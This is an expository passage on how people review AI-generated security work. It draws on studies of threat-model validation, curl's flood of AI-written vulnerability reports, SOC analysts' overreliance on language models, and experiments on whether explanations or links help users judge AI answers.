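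The hardest part is noticing what is missing, because the reviewer needs all of this knowledge at once and nothing on the page prompts them to use it.

### Why a bogus threat is easier to catch than an omission

An attack works only if several conditions hold together. For SQL injection on the clinic's login form, the form must accept free text, the text must reach the database, and the database must run it as a command. A reviewer who can show that one of these conditions fails may strike out the entry. She can see from the entry where to look, and she doesn't need to be able to write a threat model. Confirming a real threat takes longer, since she has to check every condition.

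When a threat model omits an attack, she has no conditions to check. To notice that the reset codes are missing, she has to ask who can read an ordinary text message and work out what they could do with it, as she would if she were writing the threat model herself. She doesn't know where the gaps are, so she has to do this for the whole system.

Some bogus threats are hard to reject too. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, observe that a practitioner may be able to judge SQL injection on an exposed web page from its description alone, but may need to check the diagram, the requirements or a catalogue of attacks to judge threats specific to one kind of system. In one of their bogus threats, an attacker with no account submits code to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They call it bogus because GitHub lets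 a project's owner set rules that protect the code from such changes. To reject the threat for that reason, a reviewer has to know that the rules exist and that the owner has turned them on, and neither fact is in the threat description.

### How many threats do trained people find?

If spotting omissions takes much the same skill as writing a threat model, then how well people write threat models without AI gives a rough idea of what to expect from reviewers. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) measured this with 57 students in the last year of a master's degree in computer science. In teams of three to five, the students applied STRIDE to a system for publishing newspapers online. They had a 50-page description of the system, a catalogue of typical threats and about ten days. They also had several hours of lectures, whereas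 most practitioners at Microsoft had at most two hours of training, according to Shostack, whom the paper quotes.

In the first two years of the study, the design had no security features. In the third year, the students added ways to check who users were and what they were allowed to do.

| | First two years (10 teams) | Third year (4 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct threats per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
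| Precision | 81% | 76% |
| Recall | 36% | 31% |

An average team in the first two years listed 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. The rate of 1.8 an hour excludes the time spent writing up the findings, and including it halves the rate. Teams varied widely, with one finding 53 of 55 threats and another finding 8 of 60. The first team also listed 15 incorrect threats, but 78% of the threats it listed were still correct, so being thorough didn't make it much less accurate. Teams that spent longer did not reliably find more threats.

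Two security experts counted the missed threats by going through the catalogue and marking every applicable type that a team had not illustrated. The students had the same catalogue to work from, so they lacked thoroughness more than imagination. Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that the number of possible threats had overwhelmed the students. The experts didn't count a threat as missed if it wasn't in the catalogue, and the clinic's reset codes might not be in it.

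Suppose the clinic hired a reviewer who was as good as these teams. The site has 50 real threats, and the chatbot's list contains 30 of them. If she works through the system herself without looking at the list, she will find 36% of the 50, or 18 threats, in about 10 hours. If the threats she finds are no more likely than the others to be on the list, about 7 of them will be new. Recall then rises from 60% to 74%, and neither she nor the chatbot has found the remaining 13 threats.

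Even that is probably optimistic, because people and models are likely to find the same obvious threats. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six AI tools with the work of human novices and experts on two systems that used biometric login. The tools did poorly overall and were particularly bad at finding expert-level threats. If that still holds, machine-written lists tend to miss threats that only an expert would think to look for. However, the study matched threats automatically by the similarity of their wording, and current models may do better.

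Professionals seem to work faster than the students in *A descriptive study*. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), an industrial case study, one team used STRIDE and another used a variant that aims for fewer threats. The teams found 3 and 2.6 correct threats an hour, and the assessors found no incorrect ones. But they could not judge 15 of the STRIDE team's 27 threats, because the descriptions contained too little information. For instance, the team had agreed that someone could hack the phone but had not discussed how. If all 15 were wrong, the team's precision would be 44% instead of 100%. Even a skilled reviewer can't judge a threat described like that without doing the missing analysis herself.

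### Who decides which threats are missing?

Every figure for recall depends on somebody's list of the real threats, and the experts who write such lists may disagree or miss threats. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) instead used two applications that programmers had deliberately filled with security flaws for teaching and testing, and counted how many of the known flaws a threat model covered. They compared their own tool, which uses GPT-5, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which doesn't use a language model. Both tools received only diagrams and descriptions at first.

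On a mock bank with 63 known flaws, the GPT-5 tool covered 46 and Microsoft's tool covered 35. The GPT-5 tool covered 54 with extra project documentation and 52 with still more. The two outputs together covered 58, since each included several flaws that the other missed. Merging them raised recall without requiring any skill from the reviewer, but gave her a longer list to check.

These scores are not comparable with the students' much lower 36%, because a single general entry may cover a known flaw, whereas Scandariato and colleagues required an example of each type of threat in the catalogue. Adamov and colleagues also didn't count false positives. They argue that a threat with no matching flaw may still be valid, since the number of valid threats has no upper limit. An expert still had to decide whether each entry matched a flaw, so their method reduces but doesn't remove the need for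 judgement.

The clinic's developers have no list of known flaws. If GPT-5 and its successors find most of the threats in a system like theirs, the few that remain will be even harder for the developers to spot. A reviewer who finds nothing to add will then have trouble telling whether the model's list of threats is complete or she has missed something.

### Telling real threats from bogus ones

Mbaka and Tuma ran a small pilot on the easier task of deciding which threats on a list are real. They gave 41 master's students four and a half hours of training and then two scenarios, one about updating code on GitHub and the other about starting a program on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. Each scenario came with five real threats and five bogus ones. The students selected the threats they thought were real and wrote a short justification for each.

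Mbaka and Tuma randomly assigned the students to four groups. One group had only the written scenario. The others had the scenario plus a data flow diagram, ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, or both. Students with ChatGPT were given the text of each threat to paste in, and they wrote their own requests for help.

Mbaka and Tuma report the average number of real and bogus threats that each group accepted. Those averages are enough to calculate precision, but precision depends on how freely a person accepts threats and how many of the threats she sees are real, as well as on her ability to tell real threats from bogus ones. A simple measure of that ability, *discrimination*, is the share of real threats accepted minus the share of bogus ones accepted. A perfect judge scores 100 points, and someone who accepts both kinds at the same rate scores 0.

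Psychologists often prefer a measure called *d′* ("d-prime"), which allows for the fact that some people accept almost everything and others almost nothing:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here *H* is the share of real threats accepted, *F* is the share of bogus threats accepted, and *z* converts each share into a distance along a bell curve, in standard deviations. Someone who can't tell real threats from bogus ones has a *d′* of 0. For the students without any aid, *d′* is z(0.74) − z(0.31) = 0.64 + 0.50, or about 1.1.

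| Aid | Real threats accepted, of 10 | Bogus threats accepted, of 10 | Precision | Discrimination (points) | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 70% | 43 | 1.1 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 63% | 25 | 0.6 |
| ChatGPT | 9.4 | 4.7 | 67% | 47 | 1.6 |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 | 52% | 7 | 0.2 |

Students who had only ChatGPT accepted more bogus threats than students with no aid, 4.7 against 3.1. But they also accepted more real threats, and they separated the two kinds at least as well as the unaided group. Accepting more bogus threats therefore doesn't by itself show that ChatGPT made students gullible. The group with both aids did worst, accepting bogus threats almost as readily as real ones. Its precision was close to the 50% expected from random choices.

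Half of the threats were bogus, which is a much higher share than on a decent list. If the same acceptance rates applied to the list of 44 threats from the clinic, of which 8 are bogus, an unaided student would leave in about 2 or 3 bogus threats and strike out 9 real ones. A student with ChatGPT would leave in about 4 bogus threats and strike out only 2 real ones. Since a missed threat can cost the clinic far more than a wasted afternoon, the student with ChatGPT would be the better reviewer. (People may of course behave differently when bogus threats are rarer.)

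Mbaka and Tuma reviewed the conversations and found that everyone who had ChatGPT took its first advice. This looks like automation bias. If the students simply passed on ChatGPT's answers, their scores also reflect GPT-3.5's judgement more than their own, and it is hard to explain why having a diagram would make the results so much worse. Students in both groups pasted in the same threats and followed the same model, so the difference may come from how they worded their questions, variation in ChatGPT's answers, or who happened to be in each group. Mbaka and Tuma describe recording the conversations for threats that students selected as real. If they recorded only those, they could not have seen a student reject a threat that ChatGPT had labelled real.

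Having to justify each threat they accepted should have discouraged students from accepting too many. It probably didn't deter those with ChatGPT, because the model had just given them a justification.

These results are weak evidence about reviewers. Each group had only about ten students, so one student who accepted all ten bogus threats instead of five would raise the group's average by half a threat. The paper reports averages without their spread, so readers can't tell whether the gap between 43 and 47 points is meaningful. Of the 21 students who had ChatGPT, 10 were new to security, 9 had attended some lectures and 2 had hands-on experience. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old. A current model would probably give better first advice, and students who followed it blindly would then score higher without being better judges.

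Mbaka and Tuma presented the pilot as preparation for a larger experiment with practitioners, whom they planned to recruit through sites such as Upwork or Prolific. They do not appear to have published results from that larger experiment. Until someone runs one like it, the pilot remains the most direct test of whether a language model helps people validate threats, but it can't show how well experienced people would do.

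### Does a diagram help?

In the pilot, the two groups with a diagram accepted fewer real threats than the two without one, even though a diagram ought to help a reviewer who doesn't know the system well. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and Mbaka and Tuma treat it as minor, concluding that the diagram had no strong effect either way.

*Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, larger experiment with a similar task, in which 98 students in two countries judged a list of real and fabricated threats. Some also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which the parts of a system exchange messages. Students found the data flow diagram more useful when they also had a sequence diagram, but in that condition the data flow diagram did not significantly affect how well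 they judged the threats.

The most likely reason is that a diagram supplies only some of the knowledge a reviewer needs. The clinic's drawing shows an arrow from the server to the message provider, but it doesn't show that the texts contain readable reset codes or what someone could do with one. A diagram may be more useful for finding omissions, because it reminds the reviewer that the provider exists, but neither experiment tested that.

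### Do people know when they are judging badly?

The students in the diagram experiment thought the drawing helped more than it measurably did. A reviewer who can misjudge her tools may also misjudge her own work, and if she doesn't realize that she can't judge a threat model, she may not ask for help.

Shostack was struck by one student's reaction to reviewing chatbot output on his course, which he quotes on the Shostack + Friends Blog: "Before this course, I would have accepted this as a good threat model!" The remark suggests that the student had lacked the skill to see the faults and hadn't known it. Encouragingly, a short course seems to have been enough to change this, although it may partly have taught the student to prefer threat models done Shostack's way. But this is a single sentence quoted by the person who sells the course, and he doesn't describe the threat model or its faults.

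Scandariato and colleagues saw something similar in their student teams, which rated the steps of STRIDE as easy or of normal difficulty while missing about two thirds of the threats. In discussions at the final exams, the students seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more of them. With only ten teams this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that people who understand a task better can also better tell how they might be failing at it.

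Experiments on code offer more evidence, because graders can tell whether code is secure more easily than whether a threat model is complete. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave programming tasks to 47 people, two thirds of them undergraduates. All of them could search the web, and 33 could also use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model.

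| Task | Secure answers with assistant | Secure answers without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files in one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Write out a number with commas | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks, yet on every task they rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. One participant who was weak in JavaScript explained, "I trusted the machine to know more than I did". Among people with the assistant, those who wrote secure answers trusted it less. On the folder task, their average trust was 1.5, compared with 4.0 for those who wrote insecure answers, though only about four people wrote secure ones. Skill may explain both the better answers and the lower trust. On most tasks, people with security experience copied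 the assistant's output less often than people without that experience. On the database task, for instance, the rates were 7% and 25%.

The harm to security is less certain than the paper's abstract suggests. When Perry and colleagues combined all five tasks and adjusted for people's experience and training, the difference between the groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). In the database task, which is the closest to the clinic's SQL injection entry, 36% of people with the assistant wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection. The paper gives the share without the assistant as 7% in its text but 21% in its table, and the difference between the groups is statistically significant only if 7% is correct.

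Later studies have not consistently found that assistants make code less secure. For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 professional developers through a freelancing site. Each completed one task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without it. The tasks were to set up an encrypted connection to a server and to get a user's permission to read a Gmail inbox. Copilot helped the developers write working code but made no significant difference to its security. Two earlier experiments reviewed in the paper had mixed results. In one, Codex increased critical security bugs by at most 10%, and in the other, Copilot improved security only on the harder problem.

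The finding that people assess their own work poorly has held up better. Mousavi and colleagues told the 44 developers beforehand that the study would evaluate security, but only two mentioned it in their requests to Copilot. Many didn't recognise that their finished code was insecure. The developers were professionals, though the study didn't require a background in security.

This kind of mistake resembles an omission in a threat model. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), which interviewed 15 professional engineers and observed them coding, describes assistants' code as functionally plausible but incomplete in its security unless the engineer asks for more. A program that accepts any server's certificate still connects normally, so the developer can't tell from its behaviour that a check is missing.

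One small pilot points the other way. Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, asked eight PhD students to repair faulty programs, with and without GPT-4o mini. They ran hidden tests to find "fake fixes", repairs that pass the visible functional tests but leave the program insecure. They expected more fake fixes with the model, but found none in 16 attempts with it and two in 16 attempts without it. The difference is far too small to be significant, and Biolo and colleagues are keeping their original hypothesis for a planned study of 60 people. Some participants in the pilot were confused about whether their repairs were correct.

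Hidden tests can show a programmer that her confidence was misplaced, but the clinic's developers have no such test for their threat list. They could estimate how well they review by taking a machine-written threat model of a practice system such as the mock bank, adding whatever they think is missing, and comparing the result with the system's published flaws. If they add nothing and the list lacks ten of those flaws, they will know that their review missed ten, which they could not have learned by reviewing the clinic's list.

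## What happened when AI-written security reports reached human reviewers?

Most of the reviewers in these experiments were students or paid recruits, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Maintainers of open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse) make similar judgments with real consequences. Strangers send them reports of security flaws, many now written by language models, and they have to decide whether each flaw exists and whether it matters.

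### How false reports ended curl's rewards

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and a great many phones, cars and televisions contain its code. The project used to run a bug bounty, which pays anyone who reports a real vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Then plausible reports of flaws that didn't exist began to arrive. In slides for a talk, the project's leader, Daniel Stenberg, put this AI "slop" at 30 to 70% of submissions, though he said the exact rate was hard to assess. Two years earlier the problem had not existed.

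According to the slides, many reporters thought they had found real vulnerabilities because they believed AI could find them and they couldn't tell its false claims from true ones. Two people therefore reviewed each report, first the person who ran the model and decided to submit the result, and then an experienced maintainer. The confident analysis convinced the person who submitted it, much as Shostack would expect. Nothing in Stenberg's account suggests that it often convinced the maintainers, but they had to spend time refuting it.

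Stenberg tried several remedies, according to LWN, a news site for Linux developers. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned people who used it, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. He ended the bounty in January 2026, by which time the team was confirming fewer than 5% of reports as vulnerabilities, according to *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI in bug reporting.

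### Why good writing used to help

Before language models, a careful security report took hours to write. The reporter had to name the faulty part of the program, explain how an attacker's data could reach it and describe what would happen next. This was fairly easy for someone who had done the analysis, but anyone else would have had to invent the details, and people who knew enough to invent convincing ones usually knew enough to see that the flaw wasn't there. Good writing was therefore some evidence of good analysis, and a busy maintainer could reasonably read the best-written reports first.

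Suppose 15 of every 100 reports describe a real vulnerability, and 12 of those 15 are well written, compared with 17 of the 85 false ones. A well-written report then has a 12 in 29 chance of being real, or 41%. The maintainer can read those 29 carefully and skim the other 71, which contain only three real vulnerabilities. If everyone starts using a model to write reports, all 100 will seem well written. The chance that a well-written report is real then falls to 15%, and the maintainer has to read all 100 carefully.

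The old signal was never perfect, and Stenberg notes in his slides that people write slop too. It also worked against anyone who found a real flaw but explained it badly, like the reporters of those three vulnerabilities. Using a model to write the report helps such people, but it also takes away one way for maintainers to sort the reports they receive.

### Better reports and more work

After the bounty ended, the project briefly took security reports on GitHub, which Stenberg (2026) calls a mistake in *curl security moves again*. On 1 March it returned to HackerOne, a site for receiving security reports, but still paid no rewards. The reports after that were much better, even though almost all of them involved AI. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the team was confirming 15 to 16% of them, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the flood. More of the remaining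 reports also described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities.

When a reader asked what the project had changed, Stenberg, who posts online as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". But the project had stopped paying for reports, which should have discouraged people from submitting reports they hadn't checked. That can't easily explain why reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025, or why people from more than two dozen other projects told him in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Better tools are probably the main reason for the change. The pressure has not eased everywhere. Liu and colleagues note that Google paused part of its reward programme for open-source software in October 2026.

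Better reports did not reduce the work of reviewing and fixing. Suppose a team receives 100 reports and confirms 5%, then receives 200 and confirms 16%. It now has 32 real vulnerabilities to fix instead of 5, and it assesses 168 reports without finding a vulnerability instead of 95. At curl, only six people assess security reports. *The pressure* (Willison, 2026) quotes a May post in which Stenberg says that curl was getting more than one report a day and that his wife had voiced concerns about his working hours for the first time. Stenberg's *curl 8.23.0* announced 24 security fixes in a single release in October.

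One example of "high quality" reports comes from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November 2026, each with a *reproducer* (code or steps that make a reported bug happen).

| The team's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
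| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 pointed to a real problem, but only five of those problems were vulnerabilities. This is partly because the project had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability. The completely wrong report had the issue backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. A maintainer who applied that fix because the other reports were mostly sound would have made curl less secure.

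Stenberg had summed up the new problem in October as "high volume, high quality". He wrote that invented reports had practically disappeared and that models often produced good reproducers, which had once been a complicated part of reporting. But the reports ran to hundreds of lines and were often repetitive, and models were still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at rating severity. He added that human reporters also struggle with severity. Many of the claimed vulnerabilities depended on combinations of options that nobody was likely to use.

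These errors nearly always exaggerate the danger. Stenberg says it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. Maintainers can therefore discount high ratings in general, but they still have to read each report before dismissing it. In September, someone at Anthropic used the scanner to find one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time, which could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The report included everything needed to reproduce the attack, and the team confirmed it within hours.

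### Which uses of AI go with real bugs?

The curl story comes from one project and mostly from one man's posts. Liu and colleagues looked for wider patterns in 120,918 bug reports opened between January 2024 and September 2026 in 101 open-source projects. They randomly chose 100 popular projects that met their criteria and added Linux. The reports cover bugs of all kinds, not only security flaws.

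They found evidence of AI involvement in 3,000 reports. In 2,508, a person had run into the problem and used AI to investigate it or write it up. In 396, AI had found the possible bug itself. In the other 96, maintainers suspected AI use but had no confirmation. AI-involved reports made up 0.7% of the total in 2024 and 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The true share is probably higher because people often don't mention that they used AI, as Stenberg discovered. Reports with hidden AI use count as ordinary ones, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

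About 51% of the AI-involved reports contained everything a maintainer needed to investigate, compared with 34% of the others. The AI-involved reports were also longer, with a median of 2,573 characters against 1,636. When Liu and colleagues compared reports from the same project and quarter, the gap in completeness shrank to about 9 percentage points but remained clear.

AI-involved reports were more complete, but not clearly more likely to be right. Maintainers confirmed 61% of the AI-involved reports they reached a verdict on and 51% of the others, but this difference disappeared when reports were compared within the same project and quarter. A complete report may still suggest a real bug. Across the whole dataset, maintainers confirmed 60% of the most complete reports, 49% of the middling ones and 38% of the least complete. If the same pattern held for AI-involved reports, their extra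 completeness would raise the confirmation rate by only about 1.5 points, which could easily go undetected in this study.

Completeness is also somewhat different from polish, because naming the affected component gives the maintainer somewhere to look even if the sentence is clumsy.

The results are more useful when broken down by what people used AI for. For each task, Liu and colleagues estimated an *odds ratio*, which compares the odds that a report is valid with and without AI help on that task, adjusting for differences such as project, date and completeness. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The last column converts each ratio into the chance that a report is valid, assuming that chance would be 50% without AI help on that task.

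| What AI helped with | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing and testing the bug | 2.25 (1.16–4.38) | 69% |
| Diagnosing the cause | 1.42 (1.07–1.87) | 59% |
| Suggesting a fix | 1.36 (1.02–1.82) | 58% |
| Writing the report | 1.05 (0.78–1.41) | 51% |
| Looking up information | 0.93 (0.72–1.20) | 48% |
| Supporting debugging | 0.66 (0.39–1.12) | 40% |

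Only the first two results remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Help with writing made no detectable difference, as one would expect if a model can describe a false bug as well as a real one. But the intervals for writing and diagnosis overlap, so the study doesn't firmly establish that diagnosis helps more.

These figures also don't show that using AI to reproduce a bug makes a report more accurate. A bug has to exist before anyone can reproduce it. Someone who asks a model for a reproducer and gets one that fails may never send a report, so the reports that mention this kind of help would tend to be the accurate ones. In that case, the test helps by filtering out false reports, and a test written by hand would do the same.

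AI-made reproducers also needed checking. Maintainers rejected 23.53% of those that reporters openly attributed to AI (only eight of 34), compared with 5.14% of the others. This is consistent with the association between AI help and validity, because a maintainer can reject a faulty reproducer and still confirm the bug. Even in reports they confirmed, maintainers rejected or corrected about a third of the technical claims and proposed fixes, whether people or AI had written them.

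In two of the study's examples, the confident report was wrong and the hesitant one was right, the opposite of what their tone would usually suggest. An automated security report on a program called Browser-use listed ten findings "after 23.1% false positive reduction via multi-agent review" and labelled an attack scenario "Validated". The attack required someone to control a web address that was fixed in the program's code. The clinic's SQL injection entry was bogus for much the same reason. The other reporter wrote to OpenSSL, an encryption library, "I'm not a RISC-V expert", and explained that a check for missing inputs seemed to be backwards. Claude had found the error, and the maintainer confirmed it. Liu and colleagues picked the two cases for their contrast, so the cases don't show how often hesitant reports are right.

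Often, no human judged the report. About 62% of the reports of bugs discovered by AI had no clear verdict, and fewer than 20% received a reply from a maintainer within 30 days. Most of these reports began with a model reading the code, so maintainers had no affected user to help. Reports in which AI had helped a person with a bug they had run into prompted more actions, such as running a test or asking for information, averaging about half an action more per report than comparable reports.

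Among AI-involved reports that received a verdict, the share that maintainers confirmed rose by almost 5 percentage points a quarter. But the share of AI-involved reports without a verdict also rose, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in the first nine months of 2026. If maintainers put off judging the most doubtful reports, the improvement would look larger than it was.

The study also relied on language models to label its data. GLM 5.3 identified the bug reports and labelled their completeness, AI involvement and outcome. A second model relabelled everything, and three people settled the disagreements. This process catches a mistake only when the models disagree. Both might, for example, overrate the completeness of text that resembles their own, and the process would miss it. The labels for maintainers' verdicts are more reliable, because a model only had to read what the maintainer had decided.

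Liu and colleagues then submitted 53 bugs of their own, which AI had found through fuzzing, a method that feeds a program many generated inputs until something breaks. Before sending each report, people reran the reproducer and checked how the test used the program. When the paper was written, maintainers had confirmed 37 bugs and rejected 2, a 95% confirmation rate among those decided, compared with 73% for reports of fuzzing bugs in the main dataset. The comparison is encouraging but rough, because the team chose which bugs to report and had no control group.

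### From false alarms to missed attacks

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and investigates alerts. Its analysts have long had too many false alarms to check. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. All 25 had used language models.

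Near the end of each interview, the participant rated five risks: hallucination, bias, overreliance, leaks of sensitive data, and a decline in the model's performance over time. Overreliance was rated highest in almost every interview, above hallucination. The practitioners worried most that a model would dismiss a real attack and nobody would check. One head of security said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." The ranking makes sense because a hallucination does limited harm if an analyst catches it.

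They mostly blamed human factors for overreliance. Analysts with little expertise trust the model more, tired or hurried ones use its answer as a shortcut, and a coherent explanation can hide a wrong conclusion. People may also feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine. One SOC manager described how review could disappear without anyone deciding to stop it. An analyst skips a check because the model has worked well so far, then keeps skipping it until the model is making the decisions. A few practitioners admitted they didn't always verify the model's output.

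Some saw models as most helpful to junior staff, but others argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors. Shostack sees the same difficulty with threat models.

Most of the practitioners wanted models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to people. That is sensible if a missed attack does far more harm than an unnecessary investigation and analysts have time to investigate. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft because of their size, encryption and timing, as it lacked the context that they were routine. Enough alarms like that would bring back the exhaustion that makes people miss real attacks. curl's maintainers already face a similar problem with a stream of minor bugs that models present as vulnerabilities.

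Thurner and colleagues recorded opinions rather than errors, so the interviews can't show that analysts now miss more attacks. The researchers also supplied the five risks. They defined overreliance as excessive dependence that may reduce "necessary human oversight, particularly for critical tasks", which few security professionals would call a minor risk. Ten of the 25 interviewees came from the research team's industry contacts. The account of fading vigilance agrees with what Dissanayake and colleagues heard from people in other jobs, but it still needs to be tested in a working SOC.

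### A bug can be run, but most threats can't

A maintainer who doubts a bug report can run its reproducer, which gives evidence that doesn't depend on how well or how confidently the report is written. A crash may still not indicate a real bug, because the reproducer may use the program in a way its designers never supported, and a failed attempt doesn't prove that the bug is absent.

Few entries in a threat model allow such a clean test. They describe what someone might do to a system, sometimes before anyone has built it, and many depend on people outside it. At the clinic, a test can settle some entries much further than others:

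| Entry | What the developers can test | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection on the login form | Whether a harmless database command runs on a test copy of the site | Very little, once they have also read the code |
| A flood of requests takes the site down | How much traffic a test copy can handle | Whether anyone would attack a small clinic |
| A patient denies having cancelled a visit | Whether the records show which account cancelled it | Whether the patient or someone else was using the account |
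| The message provider's staff misuse reset codes | Whether the codes are readable in the clinic's own account with the provider | Which staff can read them, and whether any would |

Testing probably explains much of curl's recovery. A tool that finds bugs can run its own reproducer and discard the claim if the bug doesn't appear, so many false reports never reach a maintainer. Model developers can also use these test results in training to reward a model for being right instead of convincing. A tool that writes threat models can check some entries against the code, but it has no equivalent test for the motives of the message provider's staff. Threat models may improve more slowly than bug reports, and may not have improved as much since 2025.

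A successful test doesn't settle how important a bug is. All 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner came with reproducers, but the maintainers still had to decide which bugs an attacker could use, and this was what the scanner most often got wrong. Such judgments make up a larger share of the work in threat modelling, and models may well exaggerate severity there too.

The two kinds of document also differ in how complete readers assume they are. Nobody takes a bug report as a list of everything wrong with a program. If one reporter misses a flaw in curl, another may find it later, because many people and tools are searching the same code. A threat model covers a whole system, so a reader can easily assume it is complete, and strangers are unlikely to write to the clinic about the reset codes.

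At both curl and the clinic, good writing is no longer a reliable sign that a finding is correct, and a large number of mostly correct findings can exhaust the people who have to check them. But the clinic has no equivalent of curl's experienced maintainers to catch mistakes. The same two developers request the threat list and judge it, which puts them in the position of the curl reporters who believed the model's output.

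## Which changes to the answer help a reviewer catch errors?

The clinic doesn't have curl's maintainers, but its developers can ask the chatbot to explain each threat, link to evidence, state how sure it is or argue against itself. Researchers have tested versions of all four requests on people. The results are easy to misread, because a change that only makes people more suspicious, or more trusting, can look like an improvement.

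Suppose the developers accept 27 of the 30 real threats on their list and 6 of the 10 bogus ones. Their discrimination, the share of real threats they accept minus the share of bogus ones, is 90% − 60%, or 30 points. Now suppose the chatbot adds "I may be wrong about this" to every entry, and the developers accept only 21 real threats and 4 bogus ones. They accept fewer threats of both kinds, but they are no better at telling them apart, because their discrimination is 70% − 40%, which is still 30 points. A change makes them better judges only if it widens the gap between the two rates.

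### Explanations and links

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and links separately. They gave 308 adults in the United States eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. In a pilot, fewer than half of the participants had answered each question correctly. In the study, participants saw an answer from "Theta", an invented AI system, and weren't told that it was right only half the time. The answer appeared either alone or with a one-paragraph explanation written by ChatGPT, three links, or both. Participants then gave their own answer, which is counted in the table as accepting Theta's if the two matched.

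| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

Discrimination starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers sounded more plausible than its right ones. Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Acceptance rose more for right answers, but Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases. Links made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and this difference was significant.

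Explanations also made people less likely to ask questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer and nothing else, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when it included an explanation. This would hurt the clinic's developers, since asking "How do you know how our server builds its queries?" would expose the SQL injection entry.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on any of the links. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer only 37% of the time if they clicked, compared with 24% if they had links and ignored them. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain all of that difference.

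The links in the experiment led to real pages that were mostly accurate and relevant. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or useless links might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy. A chatbot could easily support the clinic's SQL injection entry with a link to an accurate article about SQL injection, but a reviewer would need the clinic's own code to check the entry.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one. The researchers did not insert the contradictions themselves, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. The 70% acceptance rate is more striking than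 the difference, because those explanations included evidence that the answer was wrong.

### Evidence in the same window

People read evidence much more often when it is already in front of them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) asked 208 people to check eight claims taken from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw a language model's verdict of true or false, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes they could open to see the documents behind the verdict. They could use the verdict or choose to do more research.

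One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. The third group read a sentence that only restated the verdict and the percentage.

| Group | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict explained | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 |
| Uncertainty explained | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 |
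| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts. They also had no effect on people's confidence in their decisions or their trust in the system. (Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, reprints the experiment as a chapter, so the two are one finding.)

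About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Discrimination was far higher than among Theta's users, but the tasks were too different for a fair comparison, since these participants could ask for more research instead of having to choose an answer. The experiment had no group without documents, so it can't show that the documents made people good judges. The results do suggest that an explanation adds little once people can easily read what it is based on.

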